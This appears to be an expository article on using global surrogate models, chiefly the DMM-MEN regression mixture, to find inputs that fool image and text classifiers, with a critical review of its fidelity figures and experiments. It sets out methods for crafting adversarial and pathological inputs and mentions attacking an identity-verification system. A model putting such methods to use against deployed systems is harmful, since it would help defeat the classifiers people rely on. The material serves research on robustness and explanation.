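# Using a global surrogate explanation to find inputs that fool a classifier

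## Surrogate models, explanations and inputs that fool classifiers

A global surrogate is a simple, readable model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one to show roughly how the complicated one behaves overall. Machine-learning researchers have built such models since the 1990s, mostly to make opaque predictors understandable to the people who depend on them. A surrogate can also help someone fool a classifier, because it shows which features drive the predictions. They can try removing those features from a real object so that the classifier fails to recognise it, or putting them in a meaningless input so that the classifier accepts it with confidence. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models*, and Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, developed this second use on classifiers of handwritten digits,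 clothing images and newsgroup posts.

### A classifier as a function

A classifier takes a list of numbers that describe an input (the features) and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Das and Rad (2020) write the classifier as a function $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C$, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is the number of classes.

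MNIST, for example, is a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with one brightness value per pixel, so $d$ is 784. There are ten possible digits, so $C$ is 10. The 784 values don't identify which pixels form a stroke or a loop. If a seven is moved a few pixels to the left, a person still reads it as a seven, but many of the values change, and whether the classifier still returns "seven" depends on the images in its training data.

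Text has to be converted to numbers before a classifier can use it. The simplest way is a bag of words, which has one feature for each word in a vocabulary, recording whether or how often the word occurs in the text. The features don't record word order, so a classifier that uses only a bag of words can't distinguish "the disk broke the computer" from "the computer broke the disk".

### Fitting a surrogate

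To build a surrogate for the model under examination, called the target classifier, one collects inputs, records the target's output for each, and fits a readable model to those outputs instead of the true labels. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, does this in a few lines of Python. The code trains a neural network on labelled data, has it predict a label for each of the same inputs, and then trains a decision tree, at most three levels deep, on those predictions.

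Training the surrogate on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels makes the method useful for finding faults. Suppose a digit classifier labels every crossed seven as a two. A tree trained on the true labels would learn that these are sevens, but one trained on the classifier's outputs would, if it fits well, learn the mistake, and a person could find it by reading the tree.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found three kinds of model recognised as readable, and a more recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), lists much the same ones. A linear regression gives each feature a weight, whose sign shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score and whose size shows by how much. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on features, with a class label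 at the end of each branch. A rule list is an ordered list of if-then statements, and the first one that matches decides the label. All three become unreadable when they get big enough, so researchers usually limit the number of non-zero weights, the depth of the tree or the length of the list.

The choice of inputs also matters, because a surrogate fitted only to ordinary data describes the target's behaviour on that data, and inputs that fool a classifier tend to lie elsewhere. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an early surrogate method that adds generated inputs to the training examples. TREPAN draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, then queries the network for the classes of the generated inputs, so that every split in the tree is based on at least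 1,000 instances.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the target, and a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on. For class labels, the usual measure is the percentage of inputs on which the two models agree. Craven and Shavlik measure this agreement between the surrogate tree and the target network on test examples, and report between 85.7% and 95.9% on four tasks. Accuracy, by contrast, measures how often a model's predictions match the true labels.

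A tree can agree with a network on most examples and still miss many of the network's errors. On the task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene), the network was right on 90.6% of test examples, the tree was right on 87.6%, and the two agreed on 85.7%. Because there are only two classes, these figures imply that both models are wrong on about 3.8% of the examples. The network is wrong on 9.4% in total, so the tree reproduces roughly 40% of its mistakes, and someone using the tree to find the network's errors would miss more than half of them. On a task of predicting party from congressional votes, where agreement was 95.9%, the same calculation shows that the tree reproduces about 83% of the network's mistakes.

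When the target returns scores, fidelity is usually measured with a distance or a correlation. Guo and colleagues used the root mean square error between the target's outputs and the surrogate's. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target's scores that the surrogate reproduces. In their study, the more faithful surrogates were also longer. Those written by a language model had a median of 128 terms and reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.976, while an analyst's surrogate with 42 terms, about a third as many, reached 0.959.

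*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the design problem as a minimisation, which in simplified notation is

$$\min_{g}\; \text{mismatch}(f, g; U) + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity}(g)$$

Here $g$ is the surrogate, $U$ is the set of inputs on which $g$ has to match the target $f$, and $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity to give up for a shorter description.

A surrogate that closely matches a classifier's outputs on $U$ may still rely on different features. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 methods of summarising random forests (classifiers and regressors that pool many decision trees) on 11 simulated settings and 67 benchmark data sets. For classification, the method that performed best overall on the benchmarks was not the one that most closely matched the forest's use of variables in the simulations. This is a problem for anyone using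 a surrogate to craft inputs, because they rely on its features, while the fidelity score usually measures only how well its outputs match.

### Global and local explanations

A global explanation describes which features drive the target's predictions across all inputs or across a whole class, while a local explanation describes which features drive a single prediction. Two local methods come up throughout this literature.

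*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many variants of one input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the target's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to these outputs, in which the variants nearest the original count most. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides one prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each feature's share is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the values could become known. The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average output.

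A local explanation can be enough to expose a general fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of a single prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They concluded that the data needed repair. An attacker could conclude from the same explanation that adding a header line might push a Christian post into the wrong class.

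But only a count over the whole training set showed that the word mattered beyond one post, which is what a global explanation should show. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warn that a feature can matter locally and not globally, or the reverse. LIME also has problems as a local explanation. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, point out that its random variants make the explanation change from run to run, and that for an input far from the boundary between classes, nearly all the variants may get the same label. The fitted model then gives little indication of where the label would change, which an attacker needs to know.

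An extension of LIME explains many individual predictions and picks a representative handful. Guo and colleagues object that a handful of cases cannot describe the full mapping from inputs to outputs. They wanted to find what they call the target's general sensitivity to particular input dimensions. But a single global model can smooth over regions where the target behaves quite differently, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* notes. Guo and colleagues instead used a surrogate that mixes several linear regressions, each covering part of the data.

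### Adversarial and pathological inputs

In their May 2018 conference slides, *Scrutinizing the Weakness and Strength of AI System*, Guo, Xing and Su distinguish two ways to exploit an explanation. An adversarial input has the right meaning but lacks the features that the explanation marks as important. To make one, they blank the most important pixels in an image that belongs to the class. A pathological input has the important features but no meaning that a person can make out. To make one, they take an image from outside the class and replace its values at the important pixels with those of an image from inside it. If the explanation picked the right features, the target classifier should reject the adversarial image and accept the pathological one.

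Work that did not use surrogates had already shown both kinds of failure. Guidotti and colleagues cite one result in which an imperceptible change to a picture, such as one of a tomato, makes a neural network mislabel it, and another in which networks assign a class with 99.99% confidence to images that look like static.

The method for making pathological inputs does not always produce one, because it starts with a real picture that may stay recognisable. In the 2018 paper, Guo and colleagues gave images from outside a class the average pixel values of that class at the important positions. They found that the target would assign these images to the class whether or not a person could still recognise the object. For example, a picture of a shoe given the key pixels of a shirt may still clearly show a shoe. A person would then see it as a misclassified shoe, even though it was made using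 the method for pathological inputs.

It seems better to sort inputs by whether a person can classify them. An input is then adversarial if its true class is clear to a person and the target classifier gets it wrong, and pathological if a person cannot classify it but the target does so with confidence. The shoe counts as adversarial. This rule requires a person to look at the inputs, because blanking enough of the important pixels in a handwritten three eventually removes the three, and a classifier is then right not to find one.

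### From explanation to input

The general procedure has five steps. The 2017 paper on digits by Guo and colleagues went through all of them:

1. Fit a surrogate to the target's outputs. The target in this case was a neural network trained on MNIST.
2. Read off the important features. For each digit they drew a heat map of the 150 pixels with the most influence.
3. Form a hypothesis about a weakness. The important pixels all lay around the middle of the canvas, which suggested that the network might recognise only digits written there.
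4. Craft an input that would fail if the hypothesis is right, here a digit away from the centre.
5. Query the target with it. The network misclassified the off-centre digits.

The last step, running the crafted input through the target itself, provides most of the evidence. Until then, the supposed weakness may exist only in the surrogate or in someone's interpretation of it. Even if the input fools the target, the result needs a comparison, because the target might also fail on inputs chosen without an explanation. The 2018 paper therefore compares changing important pixels with changing the same number of random pixels.

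Liu and Yang have the best recent figures on how often a plausible reading turns out wrong, though they studied auditing and crafted no fooling inputs. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw in each (an under-predicted subgroup of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an implausible jump). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined all 32 without being told that any flaws existed, and could only query the models and compute on the results. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check against the model's average behaviour. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model at all.

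### Who would use it

A developer has the classifier's weights, its training data and unlimited queries, and can retrain it once a weakness turns up. The developer does not strictly need a surrogate to find fooling inputs, because the weights permit a gradient-based attack. This attack uses the classifier's derivatives to search for the input changes that most increase its error. The search returns one bad input at a time, whereas a surrogate gives the developer a pattern to repair.

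An auditor often gets only an interface that returns predictions. Das and Rad call a model a black box when its parameters and architecture are hidden from the user. This restriction may have little effect on how well a surrogate fits. When Liu and Yang also gave their auditor the weights of two neural networks, the mean $R^2$ of its surrogates was 0.951, compared with 0.947 through queries alone. However, they tested only two networks with 25 inputs each, and image classifiers are far larger.

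An attacker is in the same position as an auditor or a worse one, and need not be a criminal. Guo, Xing and Su, who worked at the security research centre of the Chinese retailer JD.com, suggested in their slides attacking a black-market system that uses image recognition to verify identities. The system's architecture would be unknown, but a surrogate requires only inputs and outputs. They report no such attack. Whether one could work depends on whether the outsider can query the system at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and on whether the outsider knows all the features the system uses. Guidotti and colleagues noted in 2018 that the literature had hardly treated either condition. With an image classifier, the outsider can at least see the pixels, but a malware detector may return only a single verdict per file, and its list of features may be secret.

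## Fitting a mixture of regressions to a neural network

The surrogate in the 2018 paper by Guo and colleagues is a mixture of linear regressions called a Dirichlet process mixture model with multiple elastic nets (DMM-MEN). The Dirichlet process governs how many regressions have substantial weight, and the elastic nets constrain the coefficients of hundreds of correlated pixels.

### Why one line is not enough

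A linear model's weights are the same for every input. Suppose that a network's score for some class depends only on the brightness of one pixel, which ranges from 0 to 1. The score climbs from 0 to 5 as the pixel brightens to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as it brightens to 1. If the images are spread evenly over this range, the best straight line through the scores is flat. Anyone reading its slope would conclude that the pixel is irrelevant, even though it completely determines the score. Two lines fix this, one with slope 10 for the darker half and one with slope −10 for the brighter half.

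The same thing happens with 784 pixels. The network's decision boundary, where its prediction changes from one class to another, can curve, while a linear model's boundary is always flat. Several flat pieces can approximate the curve, and more pieces can approximate it more closely.

Seo, Lin and Li (2021) point out in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks* that an explanation of this kind has to describe both how the inputs are divided among the linear models and what each linear model does. DMM-MEN is much better at describing what each model does than how the inputs are divided.

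### The formula

For one class, the mixture is

$$y_i \mid x_i \;\sim\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, N(x_i\beta_j,\ \sigma_j^2)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, written as a row of 784 pixel values, and $y_i$ is the target's output for it. Each regression $j$ has its own column of 784 coefficients, $\beta_j$. Its prediction is $x_i\beta_j$, the sum of each pixel value times its coefficient. $N$ is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on that prediction, and its variance $\sigma_j^2$ measures how widely the outputs spread around it. The weight $\pi_j$ is the probability that an image follows regression $j$, and the weights add up to 1.

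The formula can be read as producing an output by picking a regression at random according to the weights, computing its prediction for the image, and adding random error. A hidden label $z_i$ records which regression was picked for image $i$. Fitting the mixture means estimating the labels, weights and coefficients from the outputs.

A digit classifier returns ten probabilities per image, and Guo and colleagues fit a separate mixture for each class. They first apply the logit transformation, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, to the probabilities. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but its logit can be any number, like the output of a linear regression. The logit also spreads out the scores near 1 that a confident network gives to most images, since it turns 0.5 into 0, 0.99 into about 4.6 and 0.999 into about 6.9.

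The mixture for a class uses only images from that class. For the digit three, the coefficients describe which pixels raise or lower the network's confidence that an image of a three is a three. They don't directly describe what separates a three from an eight, and they don't show whether the same pixels would make the network classify some other image as a three.

### Breaking a stick

In principle the mixture has infinitely many regressions. No finite set of images could determine them all, so Guo and colleagues cap the number at $J$. Below the cap, the weights follow a truncated Dirichlet process, which is easiest to describe as breaking a stick of length 1. Break off a fraction $u_1$ of the stick, and its length is $\pi_1$. Break off a fraction $u_2$ of what remains, and that is $\pi_2$. The last regression gets whatever is left. In symbols,

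$$\pi_1 = u_1, \qquad \pi_j = u_j\prod_{l=1}^{j-1}(1-u_l)\ \text{ for } 1<j<J, \qquad \pi_J = 1-\sum_{l=1}^{J-1}\pi_l$$

If $J = 3$ and $u_1 = u_2 = 0.5$, the first regression gets 0.5 of the stick. The second gets half of what remains, which is 0.25, and the third gets the last 0.25.

The fractions come from a Beta$(1, \alpha)$ distribution, whose average is $1/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, each break takes half of the remaining stick on average, so a few regressions hold most of the weight. Raising $\alpha$ to 9 lowers the average to a tenth and spreads the weight over many regressions. The fitting procedure also estimates $\alpha$, so the user only has to set the cap on the number of regressions high enough and doesn't have to decide in advance how many a class needs.

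### Keeping correlated pixels together

MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images per digit, and the mixture divides these among its regressions. A regression with fewer than 784 images has more coefficients than data points, so many different sets of coefficients fit those images equally well. More images help only partly, because neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

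The usual remedy is to penalise large coefficients. An elastic net chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i\beta)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_l|\beta_l| + \lambda_2\sum_l\beta_l^2$$

where $l$ runs over the pixels. With only the first penalty, which adds up absolute values, this is the lasso, and it sets many coefficients to exactly zero. With only the second, which adds up squares, it is ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients but rarely removes any. Li and Lin (2010), in *The Bayesian Elastic Net*, describe the combination as particularly useful when there are far more predictors than data points.

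Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness and their coefficients should add up to 1. The lasso penalty is 1 whether the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5 or 1 and 0, so a lasso fit may arbitrarily keep one pixel and drop the other. The ridge penalty sums the squares of the coefficients, so it is 0.5 for the even split and 1 for the uneven one, which favours keeping both pixels. In a heat map, this difference can determine whether a pen stroke appears as a stroke or as scattered dots.

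DMM-MEN has several elastic nets, each with its own penalty strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and every regression in the mixture belongs to one of them. One regression can therefore behave almost like a lasso and another almost like ridge regression. Guo and colleagues argue that this suits data in which some groups of samples have sparser or more correlated features than others. In the 2017 paper, they state that a conventional regression mixture cannot approximate a deep network trained on MNIST, but they report no error figures for such a mixture, so it is hard to tell how much of the good fit comes from the multiple elastic nets.

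### Sampling the unknowns

The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a probability distribution over the unknowns (the prior) and revises it using the data. The prior applies the penalties by favouring coefficients near zero. Li and Lin note that the peak of the revised distribution matches the ordinary elastic net estimate.

No simple formula gives the revised distribution for all the unknowns at once, so Guo and colleagues draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This technique moves repeatedly from one set of values to another, in such a way that more probable sets turn up more often in the long run. Most of the moves are Gibbs steps, which redraw one group of unknowns while holding the rest fixed. A round of sampling goes roughly like this:

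1. Assign each image to a regression, favouring regressions that have a large weight and predict the network's output well.
2. Redraw each regression's coefficients and error variance from the images assigned to it.
3. Redraw the weights and $\alpha$.
4. Assign each regression to an elastic net, and redraw the penalty strengths.

When a computer cannot draw a group of unknowns directly from their distribution, a Metropolis-Hastings step proposes a new value and accepts or rejects it at random, with better values more likely to be accepted.

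The numbering of the regressions is arbitrary, so the regression numbered 1 in one round may be numbered 2 in a later round. Averaging over rounds would then blend two unrelated sets of coefficients. Guo and colleagues first use an existing relabelling algorithm to match the regressions across rounds.

### Reading a class and reading one image

Once the sampler has finished, many images share each regression, so one set of coefficients describes every image in the group. Each heat map shows the 150 pixels with the largest coefficients, about 19% of the image. Besides the digits, Guo and colleagues draw heat maps for convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same 28-by-28 format.

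A class can have more than one important regression, each with its own list of important pixels. The project's code page, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, has a worked example for the trousers in Fashion-MNIST. The fit produces several groups of important features, but the tests use only the regression that covers the most images. A heat map drawn from that regression is global in that it covers many trousers, but it may not apply to those covered by other regressions.

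To explain a single image with the same model, the user finds the regression that the image belongs to and reads off its largest coefficients. Guo and colleagues tested these explanations on 10,000 random images. They blanked everything in each image except the segments that the explanation marked as most important (20 for digits and clothing, 10 for photographs), then fed the result back to the network. They did the same with the two established local methods, LIME and SHAP.

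| Images | DMM-MEN | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100% | 99.95% | 94.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 100% | 98.32% | 90.10% |
| ImageNet photographs | 85.6% | 66.05% | 14.20% |

The percentages are the shares of these stripped images that the network still classified correctly. DMM-MEN and LIME perform almost equally on digits, and the large gap appears on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. But Guo and colleagues did not fit DMM-MEN globally on ImageNet. For each photograph, they generated variants of it, much as LIME does, and fitted the mixture to those. The ImageNet result supports fitting several regressions instead of one around a single image, but it is not evidence about the class-level heat maps.

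A local explanation can also expose a fault. One of these photographs contained a lion and a tiger cat, and the explanation for "lion" included the cat's whiskers. With the highlighted segments in place, the network gave "lion" a probability of 78.51%. Removing the whiskers cut it to 20.31%.

### Which regression applies to a new input?

In the earlier example with a single pixel and two lines, the rising line predicts a score of 2 for a new image with a pixel value of 0.2, and the falling line predicts 8. The right answer is 2, but the mixture formula can't pick the rising line for this image because the weights $\pi_j$ don't depend on $x$.

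Averaging doesn't help. The average prediction of the mixture is

$$\sum_j \pi_j\,(x\beta_j) = x\Big(\sum_j \pi_j\beta_j\Big)$$

which is a single linear model again. In the example, equal weights make the slopes of 10 and −10 cancel, and the line is as flat as before. Gitman, Lei and colleagues (2018) derive this in *Novel Prediction Techniques Based on Clusterwise Linear Regression*, and Wade, Inácio and Petrone (2023), in *Bayesian dependent mixture models*, reach the same conclusion for the Dirichlet process version. Statisticians had seen the problem long before. *Model-based clustering via linear cluster-weighted models* (2012) names the underlying assumption "assignment independence" and cites an objection from 2000 that it makes such mixtures inadequate for most applications.

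Guo and colleagues assign each image to the regression that best approximates the network's output for it. This is reasonable for explaining a prediction, since one can query the network first, but it means that the surrogate doesn't predict the output from the image alone. *Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression* (2025) notes that models of this type can be used to analyze existing data, but can be used for prediction only if one can tell from the inputs alone which regression applies. DMM-MEN can therefore identify promising pixels to change when crafting an input, but it can't reliably predict how the network will respond.

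A close fit can be misleading. Gitman and colleagues fitted eight regressions to about 400,000 health insurance claims. When they used the correct regression for each test claim, which they knew only because the clustering had used the outcomes, $R^2$ was 0.96. When a second model chose the regression from the inputs, $R^2$ dropped to 0.09, or to 0.38 if they averaged the regressions, weighted by that model's probabilities. They also cite earlier work in which this type of clustering fitted very well even though the inputs and outputs were unrelated, because it grouped points with similar outputs.

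Other piecewise surrogates make the division of the inputs explicit. *GLEAMS* (2024) splits the input space into boxes, so that any new input falls into exactly one, and fits a linear model in each. Seo and colleagues group inputs by the activity of the network's internal layers, merge groups on which the network behaves alike, and use a decision tree to describe each merged group. Their method needs access to the network's internals, so it doesn't work on a black box. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki select a small set from hundreds of local explanations to cover most of the data, and find that as few as five are often enough. However, they match each known data point to the explanation with the lowest error, so this step also relies on the target's output.

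### How good is the fit?

In the 2017 paper, Guo and colleagues compared the mixture's root mean square error with LIME's on three models. One was a neural network that classified digits. The other two, a random forest and a support vector machine (which is trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes), sorted newsgroup posts into PC hardware and Mac hardware.

| Target and class | Mixture | LIME |
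|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ten digits (lowest to highest) | 0.0017–0.0264 | 0.1530–0.4284 |
| Random forest, PC hardware | 0.2449 | 0.4803 |
| Random forest, Mac hardware | 0.1839 | 0.3249 |
| Support vector machine, PC hardware | 0.1597 | 0.2344 |
| Support vector machine, Mac hardware | 0.1172 | 0.1221 |

LIME's error, averaged over the ten digits, is about 40 times the mixture's. The mixture's advantage is much smaller on the newsgroup posts, and it nearly disappears in the last row. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to LIME's random variants, which introduce sampling errors that the mixture avoids.

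That may be part of the reason, but the comparison favours the mixture in other ways. The errors are measured on the same training samples the mixture was fitted to. LIME fits its model to altered copies of one image, and Ribeiro and colleagues never promised a close match across a whole data set. They also limit how many features the model may use, whereas each regression in the mixture has 784 coefficients on MNIST. And if Guo and colleagues chose the regression for each image by looking at the network's output, as their description suggests, the low error is partly due to that choice.

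For the digits, Guo and colleagues don't report the error of a surrogate that always returns the class average. Such a surrogate might also do quite well, because a well-trained network gives nearly every training image of a three a probability close to 1 for "three". This assumes the errors are on the probability scale, as the size of LIME's errors suggests. Guo and colleagues also don't measure errors on altered images.

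A separate check on the text classifiers is more convincing, though small. Random forests and support vector machines provide their own feature rankings, which can be compared with the surrogate's. The mixture's four most influential words were the same four that each classifier weighted most heavily, though their order differed slightly for the support vector machine.

The method is slow but usable. Guo and colleagues (2018) report that fitting the global model took 105 minutes on MNIST and 115 minutes on Fashion-MNIST. Explaining one image took 37.5 seconds on MNIST, 44 seconds on Fashion-MNIST and 139.2 seconds on ImageNet. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds to explain a random forest's prediction on a laptop and around 10 minutes for a large image network, but the hardware and networks differ too much to rank the methods directly.

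### The reviewers' doubts

The three published reviews of the 2018 paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are favourable but raise several technical objections. The first reviewer doubted that one regression would be enough to explain a prediction. If an image needs many regressions, the explanation may become unreadable, and the reviewer saw nothing in the model to prevent this. The second noted that the paper didn't specify several hyperparameters (settings chosen before fitting), including the three that control the priors on the penalty strengths. This reviewer also asked for evidence that the sampler mixes well, meaning that it explores the whole range of plausible values and doesn't get stuck in one region. Good mixing is far from guaranteed with 784 coefficients per regression. The third reviewer found the modifications to the standard mixture "very ad-hoc".

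The conference's official record lists no author response, but Guo and colleagues answer some of the objections in the published version. They concede that the assumption of one regression per image fails in some cases. For such an image, they propose using a combination of regressions and adding up the coefficients, but they describe this as an extension and keep the original assumption in their experiments. After reading the reply, the first reviewer praised the approach as a whole but still called the assumption "quite strong".

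The published paper gives running times for the sampler but no measurements of mixing or convergence. It still doesn't give values for the three hyperparameters, so anyone repeating the experiments has to look for them in the code. These gaps matter particularly for the heat maps, because a sampler that got stuck could rank the pixels differently on a second run, and Guo and colleagues don't report how stable the ranking is.

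### Sequences and large images

Guo and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The first is that DMM-MEN treats features as independent of one another in time, so it may work poorly on recurrent networks, whose response to one item in a sequence depends on the items before it. They changed the penalty to deal with this in LEMNA, a later method for security classifiers.

The second limit is the number of features. VGG16, the ImageNet classifier that Guo and colleagues tested, takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 values per image, compared with 784 for a digit. There isn't enough data to estimate that many coefficients for several regressions, and even with enough data, the fitting would take a great deal of computation. Compressing the images first could help, but they found that even the best available compression did not preserve the overall distribution of the data well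 enough. They therefore explained only individual photographs for ImageNet and produced no class-level heat maps.

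## Crafted digits, clothing images and newsgroup posts

Guo and colleagues drew two other hypotheses from their 2017 heat maps, besides the idea that the digit network might read only centred digits. The pattern for the digit one suggested that the network could handle some rotation, but perhaps not much. The patterns for four and nine looked alike, so the network might confuse them. The researchers made images by hand to test the hypotheses about position and rotation, but report no such test for fours and nines.

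### Digits in the wrong place

The hand-made digits fill a few rows of a single figure. Some are off-centre and others are rotated. The network misclassified every digit shown, with close to 99% confidence in the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues don't report how far they moved or rotated the digits, how many they tried, or whether the network classified any others correctly. The amount of rotation matters because a six turned upside down looks like a nine.

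The network can fail on digits that a person reads easily. This is weak evidence for the heat maps, because anyone who knew how MNIST was made could have guessed it. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, each digit fits inside a box of 20 by 20 pixels and its centre of mass lies at the centre of the 28-by-28 image, so the training images never have a digit in a corner. The same page lists results for classifiers trained on artificially shifted, scaled and skewed copies of the digits. LeNet-5, a 1998 network, had an error rate of 0.95% without such copies and 0.8% with them.

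Other researchers found failures of this kind by trial and error. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, shifted MNIST digits by up to 3 pixels in each direction and rotated them by up to 30 degrees. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 99.31% to 26.02%, or to 73.32% when they tried only ten random combinations per image. These searches used only the network's outputs. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with noticing the effect on MNIST in 2015.

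These figures don't carry over directly to the network that Guo and colleagues examined, which had a different design. In the tests by Engstrom and colleagues, a single random shift of up to 3 pixels did little harm (98.61% accuracy), and even the worst shift for each image left accuracy at 89.80%. Rotation did more harm, reducing accuracy to 70.98% at the worst angle. The very low figure came from combining shifts and rotations, which the heat maps gave no particular reason to try.

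Engstrom and colleagues also fixed most of the problem by randomly shifting and rotating the digits during training, which raised accuracy under the full search from 26.02% to 95.79%. Neither of the papers by Guo and colleagues reports a fix. But in the abstract of their May 2018 talk at DEF CON China, a hacker conference in Beijing, they promised to show how the techniques could help "examine and patch the weakness" of machine-learning products, according to the schedule published by AI Village.

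### Almost any network would give a centred map

A more basic problem with inferring a weakness from the position of the heat map is that a regression can learn the effect of a pixel only if that pixel varies. If pixel $l$ is 0 in every image used to fit the surrogate, its contribution to the prediction, $x_{il}\beta_l$, is 0 whatever the value of $\beta_l$. The coefficient then has no effect on the fit, so the elastic net penalty pulls it towards 0. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are blank in nearly every image, so they would get little weight in the surrogate even if the network responded strongly to them.

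So the map should come out centred even for a network that can read digits elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on shifted and rotated digits, and it stayed 98.66% accurate under the worst shift they tried for each image. A surrogate fitted to that network's outputs on ordinary MNIST images should still show ten patterns in the middle of the canvas, because their position mostly reflects where the digits were in the data. Someone looking at those patterns might wrongly conclude that the network can't handle shifts.

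Guo and colleagues therefore found the weakness by querying the network with off-centre digits. The heat map gave them the idea for the query. That is useful, particularly to someone who doesn't know how the training images were prepared, but it is a much smaller contribution than detecting the weakness.

The similar patterns for four and nine also call for caution. Each surrogate was fitted only to images of its own digit, so the similarity may only mean that people write the two digits in similar shapes. A more direct test would be to count how often the network confuses fours and nines on ordinary test images, which requires no crafted input.

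### Noise in the right places

The other hand-made images in the 2017 paper are meant to be pathological. Guo and colleagues filled the highest-weighted parts of each digit's pattern with random values. They describe the resulting images as "somewhat unclassifiable to human eyes". The network classified each image as the digit whose pattern was used to make it, with confidence close to 100%.

This is better evidence for the explanation than the shifted digits. Any of nine wrong answers counted as a success for a shifted digit, whereas here the network had to output the one digit that the pattern came from. That would be unlikely to happen repeatedly if the patterns had nothing to do with the network's decisions.

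It isn't clear how many of these images are truly pathological. Guo and colleagues write that "a good number of them do not look like digits", which suggests that some do. Bright pixels scattered along the path of a three may make a messy three, in which case classifying the image as a three is correct. The 2017 paper also has no comparison in which the random values go into other pixels.

### Blanking, transplanting and building from nothing

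The 2018 paper uses thousands of images instead of a handful and adds the missing comparison. Guo and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (a plain network with no image filters) on MNIST and convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST. For each class, they split the images into positives, which the network assigned to the class, and negatives, which it did not. They measured the positive classification rate, the share of altered images that the network assigned to the class.

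The blanking test involved erasing the 50, 75, 100, 125 or 150 pixels that the surrogate ranked highest from images the network had already assigned to the class. The share of images that the network still assigns to the class therefore starts at 100%, and it should fall if the erased pixels matter.

The transplanting test sets the same pixels in negatives to their average values in the positives, so the rate starts at zero and should rise. For both tests, the control makes the same change to the same number of randomly chosen pixels. The procedure was repeated 50 times, each time on a random 30% of the training images.

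The synthetic test compares two sets of images built from scratch rather than from real images. One set has values typical of the class at the top-ranked pixels, and the other is built around random pixels.

The paper presents the blanking and transplanting results as plots. Guo and colleagues report that the rate changed dramatically when they altered the top 50 or 75 pixels, but not significantly when they altered random ones. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. In the synthetic test, filling the top 50 pixels got about half of the images accepted, and considerably more in some classes. With random pixels, the rate stayed extremely low even when they filled 150.

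They give 50 pixels as 9% of the image, but 50 out of 784 is 6.4%. The 9% figure is close to the share for 75 pixels, which is 9.6%. The error makes their attack look less effective than it was, because it overstates how much of the image the attack needed.

Transplanting is the most informative of the three tests because the heat map could easily have failed it. The surrogate for threes was fitted only to threes, so the fit did not guarantee that the same pixels would turn a seven into a three, but according to the plots they did.

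Guo and colleagues' claim that bright enough values at the important pixels will get any image into the class with high confidence is stronger than these results support. With 50 pixels, about half of the synthetic images failed to get into the class. The positive classification rate also measures how many images the network accepted, not how confident it was.

### What the random pixels rule out

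Random pixels are an easy baseline to beat on MNIST. The box that holds each digit covers 400 of the 784 pixels. The other 384, or 49%, are blank in most images, though centring by mass pushes parts of some digits into them. Of 50 pixels picked at random, about 25 will fall in this margin, where blanking usually changes nothing. Many of the rest will land on background inside the box. The transplanting control has the same problem. The average three is also blank in the margin, so the change mostly replaces blank pixels with blank pixels.

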